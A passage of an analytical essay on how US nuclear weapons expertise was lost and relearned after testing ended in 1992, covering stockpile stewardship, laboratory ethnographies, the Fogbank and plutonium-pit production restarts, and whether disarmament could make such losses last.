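The designers had an obvious reason to say all this. Arms-control advocates wanted to ban nuclear tests, and the laboratories argued that only testing could keep the weapons reliable. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that some of the testimony was part of the laboratories' campaign against a ban, and that some could be the self-justification of an elite whose jobs were in danger.

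Gusterson's work strengthens the objection. He arrived in Livermore as a graduate student in 1987, and in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* he says the laboratory mainly produced tests, since other sites manufactured the weapons. In NukeWatch's *Nuclear Tests Have Changed, but They Never Really Stopped* he adds that almost all tests were for developing new designs, and very few checked whether an existing weapon still worked. If so, the laboratories defended testing as a guarantee of reliability although they had seldom used it to check reliability directly.

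MacKenzie and Spinardi have two replies. First, they limit the claim to the weapons their interviewees knew best. The military wanted small, light warheads that used scarce materials sparingly, so designs were close to the point where a slight change could spoil their performance. Everyone involved agreed that such designs needed experienced judgement, whereas one source described much of the physics of simpler weapons as "quite forgiving". Second, they point to the record of how nuclear weapons spread, which does not depend on what designers say about themselves. That record supports them less than they hoped, because the wait for fissile material explains so much of the delay.

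Better support comes from Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and one of their interviewees, who publicly disagreed with his laboratory about testing. He told Congress that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests by relying on experienced designers' judgement and making new copies of weapons as they aged. He therefore agreed with the laboratories that this judgement mattered. Supporters of a ban often accepted the laboratories' other claim, that design skills would decline without tests. McNamara (2006) recounts in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* that since the 1950s they had argued for a ban partly because it would weaken countries' ability to develop new weapons. People with opposite interests thus agreed that designers' skills were hard to replace, though they disagreed about whether those skills would survive without tests.

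### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a permanent test ban might lead to an "accidental uninvention". Governments would keep their weapons, but the people with experience of testing would retire, and their successors would have to decide whether changes in ageing weapons mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi based this worry partly on a smaller precedent, the three years from 1958 when the United States voluntarily stopped testing. Older interviewees remembered how the pause had affected the laboratories.

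Designers relied more on the codes because they had little else to go on, and they also came to trust the codes more. Some of the senior staff left towards the end of the pause in testing. One interviewee recalled that young people really believed their calculations once "the old timers" had left. Another said people lost touch with reality. After testing resumed, a test of how ageing affected weapons showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated its effects, and designers began to doubt many of the weapons in the stockpile.

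This precedent is useful because it shows how a loss of judgement might look to the people experiencing it. Nobody reported being unable to do the work, and confidence rose while the understanding behind it was wrong. But three years is far too short for a generation's skill to disappear, and the accounts are memories from some thirty years later, given by people who mostly had reason to dislike moratoriums. It is also unclear whether the departed veterans would have caught the mistake. The laboratories had a wrong model of a physical effect, which a single test exposed, and experienced people can have wrong models too.

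The weapons of that period tolerated errors better than later ones, so a similar error could be more serious today. But designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they now understood the effects that had surprised them, and their codes had improved enormously. The two sociologists expected the better codes to make overconfidence worse, especially since computers could now show a simulated explosion as a convincing picture.

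Some people at Los Alamos shared the worry. In 1993, for its fiftieth anniversary, the laboratory brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One feared that far too many people would be willing to certify new or altered weapons with very little data. Another said that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and the record shows no disagreement. A third imagined a team noticing, twenty years later, that a stored weapon looked different, and wondered whether the team could rely on the laboratory's answer.

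### How testing ended

Los Alamos conducted the last American nuclear test, called Divider, on 23 September 1992. According to Brumfiel (2025), a radio report, the United States has carried out more than a thousand tests since 1945. Congress had just imposed a moratorium on testing, which Senator Mark Hatfield attached to a bill funding a particle accelerator in Texas. President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the bill because he believed he needed the accelerator to win the state.

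The moratorium allowed up to fifteen more tests, to prepare the stockpile for a permanent ban. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, held a two-day meeting to hear why the laboratories needed them. The directors brought a full-size model of a nuclear weapon cut in half. To their dismay, O'Leary had also invited Kidder and two other physicists who wanted a test ban. Gusterson later interviewed ten attendees, and although their accounts differ, they all said the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one of the directors offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same funding.

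The result was stockpile stewardship, a programme intended to keep American nuclear weapons safe, secure and reliable without nuclear test explosions (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026, *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*). Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and had grown to over $8 billion by 2015. It paid for powerful supercomputers and several large machines, including the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which uses the world's most powerful laser to study fusion. The laboratories also continued underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

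Within about ten years, Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to insisting that they weren't. This makes the laboratories' earlier statements about testing look partly like a negotiating position, though individual designers may still have been sincere. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, recalls in Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* that his weapons designers were "extremely skeptical" of working without tests, and that he overruled them.

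### What McNamara saw at Los Alamos

Laura McNamara, an anthropologist, arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there. The laboratory's workforce had fallen from about 15,600 in 1993 to under 12,500 in 1995. From 1993 to 1996, the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

Staff joked to her about being relics and dinosaurs. A senior engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her whether anthropologists helped Native Americans preserve their stories and art, and how to save a dying culture. A designer she calls Robert said that weapons design had never had anything like a bar examination, because nuclear tests had shown who was good at it. He did not know who would certify the next generation of experts.

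The losses were uneven. Diagnostic physicists, who designed the instruments for underground tests, had been among the most powerful groups in the laboratory but were now hardly recruiting. Their average age was 49 in 2000, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in the previous four years. The weapon designers were doing better. A young physicist who had joined the design division after an Ivy League doctorate told McNamara that he was "learning the lore" while working closely with two respected senior designers.

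The number of people with test experience can only go down. A designer needed five years' experience to be useful, so one who joined at 28 and reached that point by the time of Divider would be about 67 in 2026. Hardly anyone still working full-time can have led the design of a device that exploded, although some will have been junior members of a test team.

### Attempts to save the knowledge

The laboratories started trying to preserve what the older staff knew soon after testing stopped. McNamara describes several of these projects.

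| Project | Laboratory | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Weapons Archiving Program, early 1990s | Los Alamos | Scanned and stored old records |
| Nuclear Weapons Information Project, 1993, later a group covering the whole complex | Livermore | Coordinated the preservation of records, including with Britain |
| Knowledge Preservation Project | Sandia | Filmed veterans discussing past projects, with searchable transcripts |
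| TITANS, late 1990s | Los Alamos | Two-year classified course for new designers, with a thesis examined by senior ones |
| Weapons Intern Program | Sandia | A year's training for about a dozen junior engineers at a time |

Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons and links the two design laboratories to the military.

None of the three laboratories fully committed to this work. Most of the staff were busy with the weapons they had to certify that year, and some people doubted that stewardship required the whole range of design and testing skills. Others objected on political or security grounds. In 1998 Sandia described a guided-bomb project as practice for its engineers, but abruptly cancelled it after critics accused the laboratory of evading limits on weapons design. A year later an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a searchable database of everything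 the laboratories knew would be an ideal target for spies, and the laboratories never built one. Secrecy thus made it harder to write tacit knowledge down, because a complete written record would be easier to steal.

McNamara thinks the archives would have achieved little even with full support. She argues that knowledge is something people do together and cannot be stored. During the Cold War, a memo or drawing was part of the preparations for a particular test. After the test, the activity that had given it meaning was over, and a reader decades later would have to find a new use for it.

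One of McNamara's own examples suggests that she goes a little too far. She watched a retired scientist add notes to data from a 1980s test to explain what might have distorted the measurements, which somebody without test experience would not know. "This is all in my head," he told her, but he was writing some of it down. In Collins's terms, he was recording relational knowledge. His notes would be much less useful to a reader who had never handled test data, so McNamara is probably right that archives need a working community of readers, which stewardship provided.

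She was more impressed by TITANS, though for its stories more than its technical content. Veterans filled their lectures with stories about embarrassing failures and designers who had made a seemingly impossible idea work, and the students came to see themselves as the next members of the same profession. This helps explain why people kept joining, but it is weaker evidence that they became as good as their teachers, since a newcomer can absorb a profession's stories and confidence without all of its skill.

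By 2006 McNamara found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", considering how many experienced people they had lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi had thought a serious accident or other scare might lead somebody to openly challenge the credibility of the American arsenal, but nobody had. She attributed this mainly to the government's continuing demand for nuclear weapons. As long as national leaders believed they needed the laboratories, the laboratories would get money and recruits, and the staff would find new ways to justify their confidence. McNamara published this as a Sandia report, so she was writing from inside the weapons complex, although she does criticise it.

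### Sims's reassessment

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, reconsidered the uninvention argument in light of what had happened since the last test. He made three points, all suggesting that MacKenzie and Spinardi had focused too much on the designers.

The skill behind a nuclear weapon is spread over many specialties, and McNamara's description of a nuclear test supports this. Designers relied on others to build their devices and run their tests, which could take several years to prepare and involve hundreds of people, including machinists, radiochemists, geologists, drillers and crane operators. She concluded that no single person ever understood everything about a test. These specialties do not all decay at the same rate, because geologists and crane operators have plenty of other work while people who design instruments for underground nuclear explosions do not. A long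 halt in testing would therefore leave a later team with some skills intact and others missing. The deaths of the last fifty or seventy designers would be only part of the loss, and perhaps not the hardest part to replace.

Sims's second point is that coordinating the specialties is itself a skill. Somebody has to know which group to ask about a problem, what order the work must happen in, and when a small change by one team will cause trouble for another. Regular testing had kept this skill in practice at Los Alamos. One veteran McNamara met was trying to record it by mapping the test organisation as it had been in 1992, with its key positions, their responsibilities and the timetable. Such a map would show a new team which jobs to fill, but it could not replace the experience of having worked together, which Collins would call collective knowledge. Sims's argument makes this kind of loss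 look more serious than MacKenzie and Spinardi had suggested, because an organisation can lose the skill of coordination while all its specialists are still alive.

His third point, by contrast, is that looking after old weapons created new tacit knowledge. During the Cold War the military regularly replaced its weapons with newer ones, so designers had less need to know how a warhead changed over many decades. Under stewardship, staff take weapons apart, look for changes, decide which ones matter and replace parts. John Browne, a later director of Los Alamos, described this as a move from design, test and production to surveillance, evaluation and response. People who do this work for years learn to recognise normal ageing. Most veterans of the 1970s did not have that skill, and the imagined team of 1993, puzzled by a weapon that had changed in appearance, would want people who did.

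This is a good answer to the idea that tacit knowledge is a fixed stock that drains away as people retire, but a weaker one to the original argument about uninvention, which supposed that all design and production would stop for two generations. In the United States, only explosive testing stopped completely. The laboratories kept thousands of people working on nuclear weapons, with billions of dollars a year, and their skills changed to suit the work. If the work had stopped, nobody would have learned about ageing warheads. Maintaining old designs also takes different skills from making new ones, and designers had much less practice at making new ones after 1992.

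### Judgement under stewardship

Designers still needed judgement under stewardship, but they used it differently. Around 2000 the laboratories began to develop a more formal way of expressing confidence, called the quantification of margins and uncertainties. Engineers calculate the margin *M*, which is how far expected performance exceeds the level at which the system would fail, and estimate the uncertainty *U* in that calculation. They want the ratio *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1. Suppose a bridge must carry 100 tonnes, and engineers calculate that it can carry 130, give or take 10. The margin is 30 tonnes, the uncertainty is 10 tonnes, and the ratio is 3.

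The method makes designers state their reasons in a form that others can check, which makes some of their tacit knowledge explicit. But somebody still has to estimate *U*. Part of *U* comes from known gaps in the data. The rest has to cover effects that nobody has thought of, and no formula gives a number for those. If the designers are overconfident, as they were during the first moratorium, they will make *U* too small and the ratio will look better than it should.

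A simple way to reduce this problem is to build weapons with larger margins, because designers need less judgement for a weapon that is far from failure. In 2006 Congress gave $25 million for work on one such design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to be easy to certify without tests. Congress later ended the project. A country rebuilding an arsenal after a long halt could choose weapons with large margins from the start if it accepted bigger and heavier ones.

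Kidder, having won the argument about testing, criticised what replaced it and proposed another way to rely less on judgement. He had wanted the United States to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, much as Russia later did. The American laboratories instead refurbished their weapons, so the designs gradually diverged from the versions tested in Nevada, and designers had to judge each change. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the weapons programme, agreed with Kidder. Their plan relies less on designers but more on factories, because materials and suppliers change, and somebody must decide whether each new copy is close enough to count as identical.

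Gusterson found that stewardship had taken over many of the social functions of testing. Newcomers learned through simulations and laboratory experiments, which senior designers could also use to rank them. Managers at both design laboratories told him that the reliability of the weapons ultimately rested on expert judgement, and that stewardship could build and test that judgement as explosions once had. Gusterson was not sure that it could. In 1995 a senior designer had compared a novice using a computer code to a drunk driver who is sure he is driving well.

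The National Ignition Facility gave him a more concrete reason for doubt. Its former director had predicted that it would reach ignition, producing more fusion energy than the laser put in, by late 2012, but it did not do so until December 2022. According to a government report from 2012, the energy from its shots fell short of what the codes had predicted. The facility's record fairly illustrates how the codes and their users perform on a new problem. They were wrong for a long time, but the experimenters could see this and try again, which designers cannot do with a complete weapon.

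### New warheads and AI models

The laboratories have more design work now than when McNamara and Sims were writing. In 2015 Congress set up a programme to keep the skills for every stage of weapons development in use and to pass them from older to younger staff. The laboratories have since begun work on the W93, a new warhead for submarine-launched missiles, which they intend to certify without a nuclear test. Tacit knowledge had by then become an argument for spending on the arsenal. Buffett (2013), an American air force officer, calls it a critical component of a credible deterrent in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*. MacKenzie and Spinardi had hoped the same idea would help people think about disarmament.

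In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. An AI model could plausibly help with a problem the early archivists could not solve, by finding and explaining an old memo when somebody needs it. It might also find patterns in the records of a thousand tests that no designer put into words, which would make some of their judgement explicit.

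A model trained on test data would not account for a faulty measurement unless somebody like McNamara's retired scientist had recorded the fault. Its advice also could not be checked against new nuclear explosions. A young designer who uses such a model will get faster and probably better answers, but will still need some way to tell when they are wrong. The drunk-driver problem could become worse if the model's answers are more fluent than those of the old codes.

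### The order to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which. Energy secretary Chris Wright then said the tests he was planning would not include nuclear explosions.

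The underground blast that the government announced in September 2026 was not a nuclear test either. The NNSA (2026), which oversees the weapons laboratories, described it as a chemical explosion in Nevada meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) writes in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a kind of hidden test that China is alleged to be conducting.

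Designers would learn something from one or two new American tests, but these would not restore the old way of training, in which designers developed judgement by making many predictions over many years and seeing how they turned out. Like the tests that ended the first moratorium, a few explosions could expose a serious mistake in the codes. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow with their own tests and use them to catch up. This is plausible because the United States has carried out more tests than any other country, so it would probably learn less from each new test than a rival would.

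### Competence that nobody can fully test

Designers can still test much of their competence. They can predict the result of an experiment that stops short of a nuclear explosion, then run the experiment. A newcomer can try to predict the result of an old nuclear test without having seen it. The two design laboratories can check each other's work. A designer who keeps failing these checks is probably not competent, and one who keeps passing them deserves a good deal of trust.

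The checks do not cover the explosion of a complete modern weapon, however. Old tests cover it only for weapons as they were before 1992, and the people who wrote today's codes adjusted them to fit those tests. Reproducing the old results is therefore weaker evidence than predicting new ones would be. This gap is less worrying for designs with large margins, and somewhat more worrying with each change to a tested design.

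On Gusterson's last visit to Livermore, designers told him they were very confident in the weapons because the experiments, the computer codes and their colleagues' judgements all agreed. Designers had also been confident in 1961. Modern designers are more likely to be right because they have far better experiments, but they would feel just as confident if they were wrong, so their agreement alone does not show that the weapons would work.

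Even when weapons could be tested, designers could not be completely certain that they would work. Gusterson notes that a test destroys the weapon it shows to be reliable, so someone must then judge whether the remaining weapons are similar enough to the one tested. The laboratories could not afford to test any design often enough to estimate its reliability statistically. According to McNamara, military planners trusted the designers because they had made many different weapons that worked. The present designers inherited the weapons and that reputation from people who are now mostly retired.

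Experience since 1992 neither confirms nor rules out accidental uninvention. The laboratories have kept recruiting, and their staff can do a great deal that their predecessors could not. But it is still partly a matter of trust that they would notice every important fault in an old weapon, or could design a new one that works the first time. Manufacturing provides firmer evidence, because inspectors can reject a bad part without a test explosion. American factories had trouble making two things they had once produced routinely, a material called Fogbank and the plutonium cores known as pits.

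## Manufacturing skills that were lost and relearned

In 1996 the United States began a programme to keep its existing nuclear weapons in service for another 20 to 30 years by replacing parts as they aged. Its factories had made these parts before, but had not made some of them for years, so the programme is a good test of whether skill decays without practice.

### How the United States stopped making Fogbank

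Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American weapons, including the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on the military news site TWZ, says the production building closed after Y-12 completed the last W76 in 1989. But the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) says the decision to end production came in the early 1990s, in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). At the time nobody expected to need more, and Y-12 dismantled everything except a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

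In 2000 NNSA decided to refurbish the W76, which required new Fogbank. The best public account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it "had kept few records of the process" and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

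NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case this failed.

Work on the substitute stopped almost immediately. The Navy preferred Fogbank because it had worked in nuclear tests, and the codes at Los Alamos were not yet good enough to show that another material would behave identically. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet its own review of an earlier W87 warhead refurbishment warned that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong. The W87 work had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget.

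The pilot plant operated from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After funding resumed in 2004, the staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA wanted the new plant running by March 2005. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The contractor and NNSA also disagreed about which safety rules applied. Late in the project NNSA chose stricter ones, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because the construction project reported to a different office. The plant opened about a year late, which left one year for relearning the process instead of two.

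### The missing impurity

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort, "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and factories. NNSA still missed its September deadline for the first refurbished warhead. It also went back to the substitute, because better codes had made that option more credible.

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal summarised by TWZ, explains what happened. Staff had reconstructed the old process from historical records, and the new plant made a purer material than the old one. But existing warheads needed one of the impurities, so NNSA had to change the process until the new Fogbank was as impure as the original.

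NNSA was producing usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008 and completed the first refurbished W76 that September, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas ready while it had no refurbished warheads to assemble. The $69 million was a little over 2 per cent of NNSA's 2008 estimate of the W76 programme's cost, although NNSA revised that estimate almost every year.

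### Lost records, lost skill and a fact nobody knew

The Fogbank team lacked records, practical skill and an important fact about the material, and these would have needed different remedies. Some tacit knowledge was probably lost when workers retired, but that explains only part of the problem.

The new team reconstructed a process from the poor records, so the records evidently contained most of the recipe. Better ones would have saved time on anything the old staff had known and could have written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi assume that the archives survive, so their argument does not depend on losses caused by poor records.

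The best evidence of lost skill comes from the pilot plant. An experienced operator would probably have known which techniques affected quality, but newcomers had to find out by trying them. NNSA conceded that retirements had complicated the work. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time the loss of skill added.

The impurity was different because the original makers apparently did not know it mattered. GAO said "almost all" of them had gone, which implies that a few were still around, yet seven years passed before anyone identified the problem. If none of the old staff knew, neither careful interviews nor a long apprenticeship would have helped.

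It is misleading to call this a lost skill, because the original makers of Fogbank succeeded thanks to an impurity they did not know they needed. This differs from Polanyi's tacit knowledge, in which skilled performers follow rules they cannot state. A cyclist who cannot explain balancing still corrects the bicycle when it starts to tip, whereas the makers of Fogbank would presumably not have corrected anything if the impurity had disappeared.

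Collins's laser builders had a similar problem, since their teachers did not always know which features of a laser were important. A visitor could copy the whole arrangement by eye, but nobody could have copied the impurity that way.

For the uninvention argument, this kind of loss is in one respect worse than the loss of skill. It can happen in less than two generations, while all of an organisation's experts are still at work, if somebody improves a process or changes a supplier. Ron Cosimi, a retired nuclear test director whom Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) interviewed for its magazine, sensibly urges scientists to write down what they are doing, how and why, but they cannot record reasons they don't know.

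It is less serious in another respect, because once investigators know that an old product worked and a new one doesn't, they can look for the difference through ordinary research, without a surviving expert in the craft. Having some of the old product helps a great deal. The Americans had plenty of it in their existing warheads, but a country that had destroyed all its weapons might have none.

The impurity mattered so much partly because the new Fogbank had to work in an old design that nobody could test with a nuclear explosion. A country designing a new weapon could choose a material that was easier to make, as American planners hoped to do with the Reliable Replacement Warhead. According to TWZ, one of their briefing slides listed eliminating an expensive "specialty" material and the unique facilities it required as one of the aims.

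### Were these ordinary start-up problems?

NNSA, defending itself against an unflattering audit, denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank. It argued, with some justification, that anyone starting to produce a complex material should expect such difficulties, and that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

In the same years, NNSA tried to develop a new material for the B61 bomb, with better properties than the original. The attempt added $11 million to the programme's cost, and NNSA abandoned it because the material would not keep its shape or perform in all the required conditions. The material had never been made before, so NNSA could not have forgotten how to make it. An organisation can therefore have serious trouble starting production without having lost any skill, and the failed batches of 2007 are not enough by themselves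 to show that NNSA had lost any.

The B61 work also went wrong because the armed forces did not pass on something they knew. NNSA wanted the new material to meet a military requirement from the 1960s. The armed forces no longer needed the bomb to work in the conditions it specified, but they took two years to tell NNSA and two more to formally change the requirement. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge. NNSA then went back to the original material. It no longer manufactured that either, so it took some from other B61s it was dismantling.

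GAO blamed the Fogbank delay mainly on management. It observed that the plant opened a year late and that the whole programme then ran a year late, a match it called almost exact. The dates also suggest that NNSA's estimate of the relearning time was about right, even though NNSA could not have allowed for the impurity. It had estimated that it would need two years in the new plant to perfect the process. The plant opened around the spring of 2006, and usable Fogbank arrived around the spring of 2008. The work might have taken longer at a normal pace, without Code Blue.

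Outside critics mostly agreed with the auditors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought poor planning contributed at least as much to the trouble as the lack of trained workers or modern buildings. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that NNSA had only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. This goes too far, because Code Blue gave it a great deal of emphasis and still missed the deadline.

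Many people who described the episode had something at stake. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the country could not keep refurbishing old designs. The warhead's opponents had a reason to call the problem trivial. The auditors were more independent, but their job was to examine management, and they did not try to measure how much skill had disappeared.

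### Pits after Rocky Flats

During the Cold War, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most American pits, the hollow plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Production stopped in 1989, after federal agents raided the plant to investigate suspected environmental crimes. The plant had been making pits in quantity until then, so production did not stop for lack of skill.

Its staff had also kept much better records than the makers of Fogbank. Jason Kritter, who runs the Los Alamos division responsible for weapons data, writes in the laboratory's magazine that the staff built thousands of pits and "documented every process in detail". Pits therefore come closer than Fogbank to the situation MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined.

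Los Alamos took over the work. It had made the first pits in 1945 and had continued to handle plutonium for research. In 2007 it made the first new pits for the stockpile since Rocky Flats closed (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, 2007). It made eleven that year and did not match that number in the years that followed.

The 18 years between 1989 and 2007 are a poor measure of how long it took to relearn the skill, because the government was not in much of a hurry. The Cold War had ended and the stockpile was shrinking. According to the Arms Control Association, Livermore and Los Alamos concluded in late 2006 that the plutonium in existing pits would last more than 85 years, which made new pits seem even less urgent.

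The Arms Control Association adds that the Bush administration based much of its case for the Reliable Replacement Warhead on the claim that the United States could not remake pits. Los Alamos showed in 2007 that it could make them, though only a few at a time. As with the designers' warnings about a test ban, the people making a strong claim about lost ability were using it to argue for new work.

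### Why output stayed low

Congress later required at least 10 new pits in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. NNSA accepted the first pit of the new series, for the W87-1 warhead, in October 2024. That left Los Alamos about two years to reach a rate of 30 a year, which is still a small fraction of Rocky Flats' output.

Much of the shortfall stems from problems with funding, facilities and safety rather than from forgotten skill. Congress declined to pay for a large new pit factory in the 2000s, so production had to fit into a 1970s research building that other programmes also used. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted most of the plutonium work there because of concerns about preventing accidental chain reactions, and some of it took years to resume. In spring 2026 construction crews were still modernising the building, sometimes while production teams worked, and the laboratory had recently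 added night and weekend shifts.

The Fogbank plant is a simpler example of a stoppage that was not caused by forgetting. Jacobson (2015) reported in *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill* that the plant had shut down after a chemical spill in December 2014 and had no date for reopening. Y-12 had been making Fogbank again for more than six years by then, and its staff knew the process well, but they could not produce any while the plant was closed.

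Skill is harder to separate from safety at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against pit production, lists press reports about the plutonium building. According to one, the laboratory broke nuclear safety standards twice in August 2017. According to another, it temporarily suspended workers who had violated nuclear protocols. Working safely with plutonium is a skill, so a safety stoppage may partly reflect a shortage of people who have it, although experienced workers break rules too. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine, more than half of the laboratory's staff have worked there for less than five years.

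### What the Rocky Flats records could and could not do

Kritter writes that the Rocky Flats documents help Los Alamos make better decisions and get better results. He is responsible for those documents, and he does not say how much time they have saved. His claim is still plausible, since a team that knows what its predecessors tried can avoid repeating many of their experiments.

Good records are of little use if nobody can find the right page. Los Alamos has built a search tool called Terrier, which uses AI to index old documents, including some from Rocky Flats, and to answer questions with material from them. It covers more than two million documents. The project's manager calculated that cataloguing the whole collection by hand would take one person about 2,000 years.

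Pit makers still need hands-on practice, even with the records. Los Alamos cannot hire experienced ones, because no other American site makes pits. Since 2020, nearly 1,000 people have taken its course on handling nuclear material in gloveboxes, the sealed compartments where technicians handle plutonium through long, heavy gloves. Trainees start with lectures, reading and tests, then practise in a mock laboratory with no radioactive material and one instructor for every three students. Afterwards, a mentor teaches them their particular process in the real building.

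A writer for the magazine tried the gloves for about fifteen minutes. Her instructor, Daniel Garcia, had worked in the plutonium building's gloveboxes for 19 years before he became a trainer. When she instinctively picked up a roll of tape between finger and thumb, he told her to curl her whole hand around it to avoid straining her muscles. This skill is somatic knowledge in Collins's sense. An expert can put part of it into words, but she still had very little fine control after being told.

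People like Garcia are the main reason the pit case is an imperfect model of uninvention. Plutonium work in the United States continued after Rocky Flats stopped production, so newcomers at Los Alamos could learn from colleagues who already knew how to handle the metal. The missing skills were mostly those specific to making pits in quantity. If all plutonium work had stopped for two generations, the Rocky Flats documents might be just as complete, but new technicians would have nobody to show them how to handle the metal.

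### How long relearning takes

NNSA needed about two years in a new plant to make Fogbank properly again after a break of roughly ten years, during which the experienced staff left and the factory disappeared. It took eight years from the decision to resume production, but much of that time went on building, waiting and moving money between programmes. Pits do not give a comparable figure for relearning time, but they show that making a handful is much easier than making dozens every year, because regular production requires a suitable building and a large trained workforce as well as a method that works.

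These periods are short compared with the two-generation halt that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, and the conditions were favourable. NNSA had working weapons laboratories, generous budgets, samples of the old products and at least some people with related experience. A country starting again after complete disarmament would have fewer of these advantages, but it could choose simpler parts, whereas NNSA had to match old ones closely enough to trust them without a nuclear test.

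Fogbank and pits are also famous because they went wrong. GAO reported on the technical problems that had most harmed the cost, schedule and objectives of the two programmes it audited. When the Defense Department complained that GAO had left out other difficulties with the B61, GAO answered that some had not affected cost or schedule. Engineers had evidently dealt with those in time, and few people outside the programme heard about them. Nobody seems to have counted how often the weapons factories resumed making an old part without much trouble, so we cannot infer from these two cases how common serious losses are.

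In March 2020 a GAO director told Congress that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced on a large scale since 1993. A record of all such production restarts, including the easy ones, would be a fairer test than Fogbank alone.

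## Whether nuclear disarmament could make the loss of skill last

NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank because the government still wanted the warheads that needed it. After complete disarmament, nobody would pay for relearning like this, at least openly, and MacKenzie and Spinardi expected many weapon-making skills to fade. But they did not think this would be enough to prevent the bomb from being built again, and they gave three reasons why a later team might not have to reinvent everything. They concluded that governments would also have to control fissile material and stop wanting nuclear weapons.

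### Why fading skill is not enough

Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child who sees an older brother or sister riding a bicycle. Watching does not teach the child to balance, but it stops the child from deciding after a few falls that the task is hopeless. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a medium-sized power could build one, and China's in 1964 showed that a country did not have to be highly industrialised to do so. Later teams also knew which materials and general designs had worked, so they could concentrate on one material and one design. Halting weapons work would not erase this knowledge, because it can be written down in a history book.

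Related industries would also preserve many of the skills. Kemp's centrifuge builders are one example. Engineers in the nuclear power industry learn the chemistry and metallurgy of fissile materials, and they use much the same mix of theory, experiment and computer modelling as weapons designers to predict how neutrons behave. Specialists in explosives shape blast waves for armour-piercing shells, mining and the manufacture of industrial diamonds. Some of the first bomb-makers, including Khariton, came from such work. A disarmed country with these industries would keep much of the know-how, but not the experience of coordinating it all, which Sims counted as a skill in itself.

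The third reason is that a later state might settle for a crude weapon, the possibility that Taylor and Teller had argued about.

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a machine without necessarily stopping it. After a long halt, rebuilding might take a state enough time and effort for inspectors or intelligence agencies to notice. They would be much more likely to notice if the state had to make new fissile material, since the plants are large and hard to hide. If the state already had the material, a fairly small team might do the remaining work in secret.

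Inspectors can only delay rearmament, so motives matter too. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who thought that in the end nations had to believe "their national security is better served without these weapons". MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that verbal persuasion would achieve this. Governments and the groups that depend on the bomb for money or status would need different goals.

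### Deterrence without weapons

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, had already suggested a way to make disarmament last. In *The Abolition* (1984) he accepted that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make the bomb, and proposed using that knowledge as a deterrent. Countries would destroy their weapons but openly keep the ability to rebuild them. A government tempted to cheat would have little to gain, because it would know that its rivals could soon rearm too. Writers on the subject call this weaponless deterrence.

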